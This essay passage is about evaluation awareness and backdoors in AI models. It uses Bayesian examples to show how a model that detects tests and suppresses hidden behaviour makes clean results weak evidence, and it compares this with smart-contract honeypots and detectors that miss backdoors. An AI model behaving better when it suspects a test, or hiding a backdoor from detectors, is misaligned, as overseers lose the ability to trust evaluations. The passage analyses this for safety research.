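A model's behavior can also depend on whether it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

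Considering that it might be in a test doesn't mean the model behaved differently as a result. But if a model does behave better when it suspects a test, a clean result is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Some honeypot contracts exploit the same weakness in testing by behaving differently on a test network.

Suppose a buyer thinks one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and a test exposes that behaviour 80% of the time. After a clean result, the chance that the model has it falls from 10% to about 2%. But if models with the behaviour detect nine tests out of ten and suppress it during those tests, the same clean result lowers the chance only from 10% to about 9%.

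Nobody seems to have good figures for the second calculation. Anthropic examined the activations of Mythos 5.2 during its own automated audits and judged that in 43% of the conversations, awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes this figure and objects that the company says little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A model might even behave worse in a test if it believes its actions there have no real consequences.

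### The missing base rate

Nobody knows how many released models have backdoors, so nobody can calculate a detector's false-negative rate for them.

Smart contract investigators don't have a complete list of traps either, but they have evidence independent of the detector they are testing. The blockchain records who paid into a contract, who got money out and whose sales failed. These records helped Camino and colleagues find honeypots that HoneyBadger had missed, and let Huynh and colleagues estimate how much investors had lost to trapdoor tokens.

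No comparable record exists for models, because companies keep most prompts and answers private and many people run downloaded models on their own computers. A programmer who receives insecure code may also never discover the flaw, or may take it for an ordinary mistake, whereas someone who cannot sell a token knows that something is wrong. An investigator who traced an attack to that code would still have to show that a particular phrase in the prompt had caused the flaw.

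Suppose a detector scans 1,000 released models and flags none. Perhaps none of them has a backdoor, or perhaps 50 have backdoors of a kind the detector cannot recognise. Good results on planted backdoors don't show which is true.

Developers know more about their own models, but they face the same uncertainty about rare conditions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely" to have escaped notice. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it argues instead that the expected harm is low. One limitation it lists is that such misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.
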